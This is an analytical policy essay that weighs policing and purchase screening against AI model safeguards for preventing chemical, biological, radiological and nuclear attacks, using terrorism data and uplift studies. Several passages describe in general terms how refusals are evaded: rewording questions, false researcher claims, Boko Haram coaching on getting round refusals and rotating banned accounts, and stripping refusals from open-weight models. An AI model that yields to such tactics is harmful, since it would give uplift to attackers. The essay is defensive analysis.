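# Actor-focused and model-focused defences against AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks

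## What are the two lines of defence?

Governments and AI companies have two broad ways to keep attackers from using AI to help kill large numbers of people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Actor-focused measures use intelligence work, policing and checks on who buys dangerous goods to look for would-be attackers and stop them. Model-focused measures limit what AI models will do and who may use them. Scholars of terrorism tend to stress the people, since an attack needs someone who wants it and can organise it. Some readers infer from this that money should go to finding attackers and not to restricting models.

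Officials group the four weapon types under one abbreviation, CBRN. *Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN) Threats*, a guide from Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), sorts them by how they harm people. Chemical weapons poison or injure, and include ordinary industrial and household substances. Biological weapons cause illness through bacteria, viruses or toxins such as ricin. Radiological weapons expose people to radioactive material, and nuclear weapons add the heat and blast of a detonation. The CBRN label indicates little about scale, since it covers both a letter containing ricin and an atomic bomb. A mass-casualty attack is one meant to kill or injure large numbers of people. There is no agreed threshold for "large", and authors set their own.

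Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using AI instead of other available sources. A model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift to somebody who owns the textbook. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers measure uplift by comparing how well people do a task with an AI model and with a baseline such as the internet alone. Experiments in making actual weapons could break laws and treaties, so researchers often use harmless stand-in tasks, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria.

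A capability evaluation tests whether a model can perform, or help a person perform, tasks that matter for causing harm. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three methods: automated tests, red-teaming (experts probe the model for dangerous behaviour) and uplift trials with human participants. These methods can give very different impressions of the same technology. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Carter Musheno's essay *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with people who had only the internet.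 But when 153 people did the work in a laboratory, AI made no significant difference to how many completed a multi-stage task. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about newer ones, but it does show that a good written plan can be far from finished laboratory work.

### Intent, capability and opportunity

*Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works on terrorism risk from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds that most of them treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Counter-terrorism analysts usually divide threat into intent and capability. The Biden administration's main counter-terrorism document, National Security Memorandum 13, used that split. The College of Policing's guidance for British police on protecting events, *Threat, vulnerability and risk* (2026), also uses it, and assesses the target's vulnerability separately.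 Canada's Integrated Threat Assessment Centre, which recommends the national terrorism threat level, adds opportunity and timing. RAND's *Terrorism Net Assessment* uses the phrase "access to chosen targets" for much the same idea as opportunity.

Intent is the wish to attack. Capability is the ability to plan, organise and carry out the attack, including the knowledge, skill, money, materials and helpers it requires. Opportunity is the chance to reach a target when the attack could work. An attack needs all three, so it is not enough to have murderous fantasies without the means, as many people do, or to have the means without the wish to attack, as many virologists do. A defender can therefore choose which of the three to remove.

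In this field, "capability" can also mean what an AI model can do. A capable model becomes dangerous only by raising the capability of a particular person, and the size of the increase depends on what that person already had. CSIS's essay compares this to a ladder in front of a gate. A trained microbiologist with a laboratory starts most of the way up, a novice starts near the ground, and the model adds some rungs to each ladder. Even if it adds the same rungs to both, only the microbiologist may reach the gate.

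RAND observes that large, geographically concentrated groups have had the intent and capability for very harmful attacks, while scattered individuals and cells may have better access to targets but less capability and less commitment to causing great harm. The fear about AI is largely that it will give scattered individuals the capability they lack. RAND's contrast is a tendency with exceptions. *Danger Zone* cites a study of nearly 400 groups active between 1968 and 2008, which found that the severity of an attack did not depend on the group's size or experience. Bigger groups were deadlier because they attacked more often.

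Lone attackers are also the hardest to spot in advance. They often radicalise in relative isolation and use vehicles or knives, which the Integrated Threat Assessment Centre calls very difficult to detect. But someone who wants a CBRN weapon has to learn, buy and practise, and each step can expose him. Nicolò Miotto, writing for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, points out that past plotters gave the authorities warning signs when they accessed online tutorials and exchanged instructions. He worries that a chatbot lets a plotter do without the middlemen and online groups, and so avoid some of that exposure.

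### The hardest step for each weapon

The hard part of building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), an assessment of American strategy, identifies acquiring enough enriched uranium as the most difficult step towards a crude device. Producing it takes industrial plants that no non-state group could build and run. A group that obtained the material might be able to find the expertise for the rest, so nuclear security consists largely of guarding and eliminating stocks. An AI model is of little use to terrorists who have no fissile material, though it could be more useful to a state that already has scientists and reactors.

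Chemical weapons depend on precursors, the starting chemicals from which someone makes the agent, and on producing enough of it. The precursor barrier is lower than it sounds. According to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), both starting materials and instructions are now widely available, and terrorists have done more harm with chemical agents than with biological or radiological ones. Most of the American agencies that the National Academies surveyed also regarded such attackers as opportunists in what they misuse. The barrier seems to bite at the more lethal end. The Islamic State carried out at least 76 chemical attacks in Syria and Iraq between 2014 and 2017, by the European Leadership Network's account, with agents less deadly than sarin and with relatively few casualties, mainly because few of its members had advanced technical knowledge. (Miotto's essay opens with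 the claim that terrorists have never managed to create CBRN weapons at all. Its own cases contradict that, and they support only the narrower point that the weapons worked badly.)

The main obstacle to making biological weapons has been laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing the work and rarely write down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had considerable resources but failed to turn anthrax into a weapon because it lacked this knowledge. AI might help most with this obstacle, since a model can answer questions when the work goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that current systems can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. It also says that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still hinder novices, and that there is an unresolved dispute over whether AI mostly helps beginners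 or mostly makes existing experts faster.

Biological weapons also differ from the rest because some are contagious. The amount of a chemical agent released limits how many people it can harm, and a nuclear explosion has a limited radius. A contagious agent multiplies in its victims and spreads to people the attacker never came near, so the toll depends on how easily the disease spreads and how quickly others respond, and hardly at all on how much the attacker made. Many biological agents are not contagious. Ricin is a toxin, and anthrax does not normally pass from one person to another. Those that are contagious could cause a pandemic, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists pandemic-scale threats among the things that AI models must not advance. *Danger Zone* notes that terrorism already has a heavy tail, with many small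 events and a few enormous ones. Contagion would make much larger events possible.

### Where each measure acts

A plot offers four places to intervene: the person, the purchase, the model and the account through which the person uses the model.

| Where it acts | Measures | What the attacker loses | Line of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Informants, surveillance, tips from the public | Secrecy, and then freedom to act | Actor-focused |
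| The purchase | Customer screening, synthesis screening, precursor rules | Materials and equipment | Actor-focused |
| The model | Refusal training, filters, withheld weights, tiered access | Advice and troubleshooting | Model-focused |
| The user account | Monitoring, bans, referral | The service itself, and anonymity | Both |

Customer screening means checking who is buying a sensitive product or service, and why, before supplying it. In synthesis screening, companies that make DNA or RNA to order check whether the requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer is plausible. Precursor rules restrict the sale of chemicals that can go into weapons. All of these measures are actor-focused because they act on a buyer, but unlike police work, they don't require the seller to suspect anyone beforehand.

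On the model side, refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and separate filters check what users type in and what the model sends back. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. They can withhold the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, by keeping them on their own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Zhang stresses that releasing one is irreversible, because the developer can no longer update a filter, watch for misuse or switch the model off. Tiered access gives verified users capabilities that the general public does not get. Many AI companies have written policies that link these steps to test results. Under such a policy, a company may restrict a model to verified users if it crosses one threshold and keep it from public release if it crosses a higher one.

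Account measures belong to both lines. In monitoring, a company searches users' conversations for signs of misuse. It can then ban a user, which restricts access to a model, or refer the user to the police or another authority, which gives investigators a person to look at. The same monitoring software can therefore support both lines, but it supports neither when somebody runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Tiered access also serves both lines to a lesser extent, since verifying users means finding out who they are.

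Policy documents also group the two lines of defence together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes training-data filters and DNA-order screening in the same short list of priorities.

### An invented plot, from intention to attack

Suppose a man called Martin decides to kill a great many strangers with a contagious disease. He has no accomplices and no laboratory training.

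For some months, the would-be attacker has only an intention to attack. He belongs to no group, so no informant has met him and the security services have no reason to watch him. One evening he tells a former colleague what he thinks people deserve and hints at what he might do about it. Researchers call this leakage. The colleague could phone the police, and a visit from them might stop him, but she decides he was drunk and doesn't call.

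Martin asks a commercial chatbot, which refuses to answer. He rewords the question and claims to be a researcher, a trick that has worked on some safeguards in the past, but a filter blocks the answer before it reaches him. A more specialised biology model is open only to verified institutions, and he doesn't belong to one. These measures have delayed him without anyone identifying him.

His account now contains a string of odd requests, and the company's monitoring flags it. If the company only bans him, he opens an account with a competitor. This is an example of displacement, in which an attacker switches to another weapon, supplier, model or target when one route closes. If the company instead refers him to the police, they have a name. If they then interview people who know him, the colleague's story will sound different than it did to her that evening.

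Martin may also stop using models hosted by companies and download an open-weight model instead. He or somebody else can remove its refusals, and nobody monitors how he uses it. Whether this helps him depends on how capable the available open-weight models are, so a developer's earlier decision to withhold the weights of a stronger model could matter here.

Even with advice, he needs materials. When he places an order, a DNA company can check the sequence and ask what laboratory he works for, and an equipment supplier can ask why the delivery address is a flat. Either can refuse the order and report him. If he had chosen a chemical weapon, rules on precursors would have applied at this stage. If the orders go through, he still has to do the work, and he has little skill. Each failed attempt takes time, during which he may order again, ask someone for help or alarm a neighbour. Searching the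 flat before he is ready would be interdiction, which means stopping a plot or seizing its materials before the attack.

If Martin does release the disease, both lines have failed and the remaining defences can only reduce the harm. Disease surveillance can detect an unusual cluster of cases early, hospitals and emergency services can treat and isolate the sick, and vaccines, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air can slow the spread. Detectors, decontamination and medical care play the same role in a chemical or radiological attack. Because current safeguards are limited, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects the use of AI to improve pathogen detection, vaccines and drugs to be a key part of protecting against attacks. These defences work the same way regardless of who the attacker was or which model he used.

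## Does a focus on actors imply spending less on models?

The actor-centric view is a position on how to assess risk. It starts with who would attack, why and with what organisation, and only then asks what a tool could do for them. No budget follows from that directly. To conclude that money should move from model safeguards to investigators, a reader has to add several claims, roughly these:

1. A mass-casualty attack needs people who want it and can organise it.
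2. Few people have wanted to attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and most of those few had little skill.
3. Their attempts failed for reasons other than missing information.
4. So a model's score in a capability evaluation is a poor guide to the risk of an attack.
5. So money should go to finding these people and not to restricting models.

Terrorism scholars often argue for some version of the first four. The fifth is the weakest.

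### Few attackers, most of them unskilled

An attack needs a willing attacker. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026), the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian warn against technological determinism, because extremist violence grows out of identity, grievance, conflict and organisation, and AI replaces none of these. But an attack needs other things too, so the need for an attacker does not make finding him the best defence.

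Suppose ten people in a decade try to cause a pandemic, and each has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of pandemics is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1. That number falls to 0.05 if the police catch half of these people in time, or if restrictions on models halve each person's chance of success. Calling the attackers the root cause doesn't change this calculation. A government choosing between the two approaches would want to know which of these reductions it can achieve, and how much each would cost.

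Few have tried, for good reasons. Most terrorist groups avoid experiments, according to CSIS, because a new kind of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and long testing exposes the group to surveillance. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. A contagious disease is a poor weapon even for the Islamic State, because it has supporters it would not want to infect.

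Those reasons apply to organisations with a cause and supporters. Byman and Subrahmanian see a bigger danger in cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death and have no supporters to lose. The FBI now has a category, "nihilistic violent extremists", for people who act mainly out of hatred of society. European officials have a similar worry. Bartjan Wegter, the European Union's counter-terrorism coordinator, told the Associated Press that some young attackers use violence to gain status in online communities, with no direct link to ideology. *EU warns of chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (The Korea Times, 2026), which carried the interview, also describes a 16-year-old Finnish boy who stabbed three girls at his school in 2025 and had written that he wanted to do something "exciting". The article's cases are stabbings and a planned murder, so they are evidence about such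 attackers' motives but not about their ability to build a biological weapon.

Potential attackers usually have no criminal record and leave no traces except perhaps online, often inside encrypted communities, according to Wegter, quoted in América TeVé's *La UE advierte de una nueva amenaza terrorista*. If very few people want to cause mass death, there will be few attacks, but the police will also have great trouble picking those people out of the population. This complicates any argument that uses the small number of attackers as a reason to rely on detection. CSIS raises the same problem about software that scores people for dangerousness, which risks flagging innocent people because terrorism is so rare and so hard to predict from behaviour.

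The number of people who have tried is also small partly because such attacks are difficult. A group that picks a truck bomb over a biological weapon is judging cost and reliability, and might choose differently if the biological weapon became cheaper. Some former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria, said that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, but they did not say how seriously. The number of people who tried when they had almost no chance of success is an unreliable guide to how many will try if it becomes easier.

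The few plotters who came closest were skilled. Aum Shinrikyo had many scientists and engineers, and the FBI concluded that a researcher in the American government's biodefence programme sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Most plotters have known much less, but that is reassuring only while it remains true.

### Why the attempts failed

People usually cite Aum's failure with anthrax as proof that information was not the obstacle, but whether it proves this depends on what "information" covers. It includes recipes, which plotters have often had. In a looser sense, it also includes the tacit knowledge that Aum lacked, such as knowing why a culture died or which of two conflicting instructions to trust. Past attempts plausibly did not fail for lack of recipes, but lack of skill is much harder to rule out as a cause.

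If past plots failed because the plotters lacked skill, that history supports keeping skill scarce, because a model that coaches a beginner through a failed experiment weakens the barrier that protected people before. If the plotters lacked materials, it supports guarding materials and screening customers. If they quarrelled, lost their nerve or talked to an informant, restrictions on models would have added little. All three have probably happened, so a general claim that AI does not supply what terrorists lack needs evidence about which obstacle mattered in which kind of plot.

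Two recent texts give almost the same account of why attacks fail but reach opposite conclusions. According to CSIS, many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft or logistical incompetence, and AI cannot eliminate these constraints. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also counts technical incompetence and poor logistics among the main causes of failure, but he thinks better access to information can overcome them. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (September 2026), he compares the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, with the Boston Marathon bombing, and attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. The Boston bombers worked from instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine, and the Oklahoma bombers had military training and a collection of manuals.

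The comparison is loose, because a truck carries far more explosive than a rucksack and no chatbot provides military training. Byman and Subrahmanian are probably right that AI cannot supply nerve, trust or experience under fire. But part of the problem with inexperience and bad logistics is not knowing what to do next, and a patient adviser helps with that. They accept this, since they expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", and they think even modest improvements could become dangerous in determined hands.

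### What terrorists already use AI for

Until recently, this dispute proceeded with almost no evidence from real users. Most public examples of terrorist AI use were propaganda, because propaganda is what outsiders can see. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes her findings in some detail.

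The former members said that both of the group's main factions used AI before, during and after operations. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Fighters used the models to identify captured military equipment, troubleshoot weapons, refine explosive devices, adjust tactics during operations and review failed attacks. One man said that AI's advice had made their bombs more powerful. Another said that the group had once sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

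Both factions set up specialist AI units behind the front line. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and passed questions up to commanders or to the unit, which queried the models and sent back advice. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State came to the camps to train commanders of the faction aligned with it. One session had 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers brought laptops and taught people how to phrase requests and get round refusals. If a model still refused, users asked the trainers for help, and if a company blocked an account, they moved to another.

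These are the recollections of people who had left the group, and Juelich does not claim to measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that AI enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Google said it had looked at the findings and that Gemini's answers were not specific enough to enable real misuse, according to tportal's *Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje*, a Croatian report relaying the *New York Times*. Meta said the research mostly concerned older versions of its models. The advice also did not always work well. The Decoder recounts how one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could clear trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump.

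There are also examples outside Nigeria. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, looked for plots in Europe and North America in which generative AI was used for more than propaganda. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026), by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, reports at least eleven since the start of 2025 and analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots helped. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit organisation with United Nations support, has a wider list, which includes more than 30 public cases of AI as an operational assistant and at least 70 deaths, according to Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT i Grok pomagają terrorystom*. Those people died in attacks where the attacker had used AI, but they might have died even if he hadn't used it.

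A dozen plots is few compared with the 486 people whom European police arrested on suspicion of terrorist links in 2025 alone, though nobody knows how many other suspects consulted a chatbot without it becoming public. The known uses also vary widely. Indian investigators say that a man accused over the Delhi bombing of November 2025 used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to build a rocket and mix its filling. DW reported that researchers believe al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali has used AI to help modify drones. The Houthis in Yemen used an AI coding tool instead of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket, according to an article by Juelich that Homeland Security News Wire excerpted.

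This evidence counts against the claim that terrorists have little use for the information models provide. Even while fighting a war, Boko Haram's commanders found it worthwhile to buy subscriptions, train staff and build a unit around the tools. But this doesn't show that a model could enable them to build a chemical or biological weapon. All the uses Juelich found were conventional, and a bomb-maker with years of practice already has most of the skill needed to use advice on bombs.

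The evidence also reflects poorly on existing safeguards. Former Boko Haram members described refusals as manageable, and Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) adds that the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit body, got viable attack plans out of four leading chatbots. Safeguards still seem worth keeping, because a filter that fails against Boko Haram may stop a solitary beginner. An armed group with outside coaches, several accounts and years to practise is about as difficult an opponent as a commercial chatbot will meet, and a beginner has none of those advantages.

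Organised groups, however, are easier to detect than a beginner working alone. Intelligence services know how to look for activity such as foreign trainers travelling to a camp with laptops and 30 commanders gathering to hear them. A beginner alone with a chatbot gives them no such activity to detect. Juelich's evidence therefore gives some support to using actor-focused measures against organised groups, and rather less to relying on them against people like Martin.

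### What an evaluation score leaves out

The complaint that capability evaluations are a poor guide to risk also appears in computer security. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) points out that risk assessment involves identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps a little in estimating its frequency. It doesn't measure whether attackers will adopt an AI tool, which depends on whether the tool cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets, needs little expertise and helps them evade defences. It also doesn't measure the damage, which depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people can attack with it.

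Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best example is phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. Studies had shown that language models write good phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Reported attacks dropped sharply when a provider of free web addresses shut down, which suggests that writing the emails was never the bottleneck. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures. Their judgement that AI assistants posed only a moderate cyber risk concerned the models of early 2025 and cannot be extended to later ones, though their point about method still applies to later models.

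A capability score alone does not give the risk, but it helps an assessor to estimate it. In the calculation with ten attackers, a capability evaluation helps to estimate each attacker's chance of success. If that chance rises from 1% to 5%, the expected number of pandemics rises fivefold even though the number of attackers has not changed. A sceptic can also wait for statistics on phishing, which is common enough for the FBI to count, but nobody can responsibly wait for statistics on AI-assisted pandemics.

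Evaluators can specify which attacker they have in mind. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an article for *Time*, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson (2026) argue that companies and their advisers are overly focused on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and have left states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. They also note that making sarin involves entirely different steps from making a virus, so a reassuring result about pandemics is no evidence about chemical weapons. Some companies publish tests on pandemics but give no details of whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks. Hersman and Nelson take actors seriously, and they propose more kinds of model test as the remedy.

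Zhang proposes that evaluators fix a profile of the attacker before they start testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. His taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes, each with several tiers. Without a fixed profile, two laboratories can both report on "uplift to a malicious actor" when one had a teenager in mind and the other a funded team. The table applies the six attributes to two very different attackers. Its entries are illustrative and do not use Zhang's tiers.

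| Attribute | Martin, the invented lone attacker | Boko Haram's AI units, by former members' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Rewords a refused question | Trained to get round refusals, with coaches to call on |
| Prior domain knowledge | No laboratory training | Practical experience of weapons and explosives |
| Organisational capacity | Works alone | Specialist staff inside a chain of command |
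| Operational infrastructure | A flat and a computer | Camps, laptops and accounts on several platforms |
| Financial capacity | His own savings | Enough to pay for several subscriptions |
| Time horizon | Months | Years |

A trial that gives one untrained volunteer an account and an afternoon is a reasonable test of the threat from Martin. It would miss most of what made Boko Haram effective, namely shared methods, repeated attempts and a supply of fresh accounts. Juelich asks for tests against groups that behave this way. The attacker's profile also affects how to interpret a low score. A model that gives no help to people without laboratory training might still save a trained microbiologist six months.

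Zhang's six attributes don't include motive or the number of people who fit a profile. An evaluation with a good profile can therefore estimate how much a model would help a certain kind of attacker if he tried, but intelligence analysts would have to estimate how often he will try, and their answer will be rough. Zhang wants profiles used alongside capability tests, particularly before the irreversible release of an open-weight model. He also quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. This limitation gives more reason to doubt reassuring scores than to ignore alarming ones.

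### From the diagnosis to the budget

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion about spending doesn't follow, because a budget decision depends on what additional money would achieve, not on which factor matters most. Even if attackers are the most important element in every plot, one more investigator might find nobody, or a cheap filter might stop a useful share of beginners. The conclusion would follow if model restrictions left every attacker's chances unchanged, for example because an equally good unrestricted model was always available, or if extra detection reliably found more attackers per dollar. Both are claims about how the measures perform, which the importance of human intent cannot establish.

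The first possibility is serious, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan come closest to asserting it. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that AI will spread slowly, as other general-purpose technologies have. A sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the institute, addresses the risk of misuse. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear non-proliferation could control. Open-weight models and paid access put publicly available capability at most a few months behind the best. A government that tried to keep dangerous capability out of reach would have to restrict more and more, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat those restrictions.

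Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models are six months to a year behind frontier closed models, which is a short lag. On some dangerous material, the gap in performance has also been small. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on biological tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

Kapoor and Narayanan want funding to go to defences downstream of the model: better screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who try to make dangerous compounds with AI to find the gaps. Several of these count as actor-focused measures, but Kapoor and Narayanan don't recommend moving money to detective work. Their main objection is to governments blocking releases or licensing models, which doesn't cover a company training its own chatbot to refuse questions about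 nerve agents. They concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help against cyber-attacks in the short run. The value of a delay of some months depends on whether anybody uses it to improve the screening.

Some terrorism scholars argue that attention and money devoted to imagined AI catastrophes are not available for countering knife attacks, vehicle attacks and hostile states' hackers, and that alarm can lead to terrible decisions. Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. This is a good argument against panic, but it compares AI-enabled terrorism with other threats and so gives no reason to favour actor-focused defences over model-focused ones. A government that accepted it in full would have as much reason to cut police work on AI-assisted bioweapon plots as to cut the testing of models.

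Some of the scholars who have documented how badly officials overrated terrorists' weapons after 2001 still think that AI and synthetic biology may now lower the barriers to making such weapons. The two views are compatible, since the earlier forecasts failed largely because the weapons were too hard to make, and that reason no longer holds if a technology makes them easier to make.

People who study attackers tend to ask for more work on models. Brobst thinks AI companies worry too much about super-plagues and too little about guns and bombs. He wants them to help police and intelligence agencies identify accounts used for illicit activities, but he calls stronger safeguards on questions about conventional weapons the most important step. CSIS says companies should have some obligation to put guardrails on the creation of dangerous biological and chemical agents, with independent tests and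 audits.

The two kinds of defence are also funded separately. Developers pay for most refusal training and filtering, and governments pay for detectives. A company that drops a filter to save money will not spend the savings on an informant, and if it also drops its monitoring, the police lose a source of leads. Hersman and Nelson describe governments and companies as working in silos. Governments hold classified intelligence about who might attack, companies hold the data on suspicious users, and neither can see the whole threat alone. They propose partnerships in which security-cleared staff from both would analyse the two sets of data together.

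## How have chemical, biological and nuclear plots been discovered and stopped?

Spending more on investigators would be worthwhile if they could reliably find people who plan CBRN attacks. The main public record for judging this is a database that START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, built from open sources. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports that the database holds 593 events from 1990 to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and the other 309 were plots that ended earlier because the plotters gave up or were stopped.

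Before this kind of database existed, most scholarship on CBRN terrorism relied on theorising or a handful of famous cases, as Binder and Ackerman (2019) observed in *Pick Your POICN*, which introduced a predecessor with 517 events. The newer count is a great improvement, but START's researchers use only public information, without restricted government files or interviews with investigators.

### What is in the database

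Chemicals feature in 76.9% of the events, biological agents in 22.3% and radiological material in 9.6%. Another 3% involve attempts to get nuclear material. The shares overlap because some plotters considered more than one weapon. Among the 284 attacks and attempts, 83.5% used a chemical agent and 28, or 9.9%, used a biological one. About half of the chemical plots therefore got as far as an attempt, compared with about a fifth of the biological plots. The difference could reflect police work or the greater difficulty of making biological weapons, and these counts are not enough to separate the two explanations.

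About half of the biological events involved a toxin such as ricin. START has recorded no attack with any other kind of biological agent since 2011, and no radiological attack since 2009.

The attacks killed at least 546 people through CBRN effects, an average of fewer than two known deaths per attack, and injured at least 5,845. Binder could confirm such deaths in only 65 attacks (23%), though for 28 attacks there was too little public information to tell. Ackerman and Jacome (2018) write in *WMD Terrorism* that many of the plotters hoped for far more, but they judge that no non-state actor has ever carried out an unequivocal attack with a weapon of mass destruction. They reserve that term for weapons that cause catastrophic casualties, widespread social disruption or devastating economic damage. Statistics on how police find CBRN plots therefore mostly cover poisonings and crude chemical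 attacks, and are an unreliable guide to how often police would find somebody preparing a pandemic.

Formal groups account for 64.4% of the events and lone individuals for 14.2%. Small autonomous cells, typically of two to nine people who share an ideology but take no orders from a larger organisation, account for 7.8%. The type of attacker is unknown for the remaining 13.7%. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an insurgency, in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Sri Lanka, and all the attacks since 2021 happened in Ukraine or Russia. Battlefield chlorine attacks have little in common with the plots that police try to prevent in peacetime, so much of the record has no direct bearing on whether policing works.

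Binder also sorts the events by ideology.

| Ideology or motive | Events | Attacks or attempts | Share that reached an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35% |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 44% |
| Unknown | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61% |
| Probably criminal, possibly ideological | 43 | 12 | 28% |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 | 68% |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |
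| Animal rights | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| All others | 25 | 14 | 56% |

The last column, which Binder labels a success rate, is only the number of attacks and attempts divided by the number of recorded events. As a measure of success, it would imply that anti-abortion extremists never failed and that right-wing extremists almost always did. Some anti-abortion extremists probably did lose interest or get caught while preparing a chemical attack, but never made the news. The low figure for right-wing extremists could mean that the police were very good at catching them, that the plotters were incompetent, or that prosecutors publicised plots that had barely begun.

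The database excludes purely criminal events, which can be large. A separate START list of 71 criminal events, mostly between 2014 and 2023, includes at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries, more than half as many injuries as the main database records in 35 years. The main database also omits four of the five toxin attacks aimed at an American president since 2012, because they were purely criminal. These cases are nearly as relevant as ideological ones to assessing whether police can find someone who has a toxin such as ricin.

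Ideological events have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Part of the recent decline could be due to delayed reporting, since cases often become public years later and START's researchers have had to add older ones. The University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, the public version of the database, was last updated on 31 December 2024, so it contains nothing from 2025 or 2026, when plotters could use much more capable chatbots.

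### How police found the plots

START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction* summarises an October 2024 conference talk by Markus Binder, who leads START's work on unconventional weapons. According to the summary, a high proportion of the plots came to light through chance encounters with law enforcement, and relatively few through informants, undercover agents or stings, in which officers pose as suppliers or accomplices. The summary gives no percentages, so "high" may not mean a majority.

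Binder cautioned that surveillance, especially American electronic surveillance, probably uncovers more plots than the database indicates. Many cases are recorded as "probable cause searches", and he thinks many of those searches followed a tip-off from surveillance. In American law, probable cause is a reasonable basis for believing that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. The label therefore gives the legal basis for the search but not what first made the police suspicious, which could have been an intercepted message, a neighbour's report or a traffic stop.

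McCann's *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* (2021), the one study devoted to the subject, has the same problem. It analysed interdictions in START's earlier database and found that successful interdictions often resulted from probable cause searches and surveillance operations, and often from causes that the public record does not reveal. The pattern varied greatly with the plotters' motives and the jurisdiction. Binder emphasises chance and McCann emphasises searches and surveillance, but they could be describing many of the same cases, since a traffic stop that leads to a search of the boot is both a chance encounter and a probable cause search.

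Chance discoveries depend on an officer being at the roadside or the border and noticing something odd. Officers have many opportunities to notice a plotter who collects chemicals, rents storage space and drives around with his equipment, but hardly any to notice one who makes a few legal purchases and works quietly at home. A government can therefore make such discoveries more likely by hiring and training ordinary police and customs officers, though this will work best against careless plotters.

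Stings have a better record against people who sell nuclear material. Ackerman and Jacome think stolen material is more likely to be intercepted when an insider or criminal takes it to sell on the black market, because police and intelligence services have become good at posing as buyers. A seller has to deal with strangers, whereas a thief who wants the material for his own bomb doesn't need to find a buyer.

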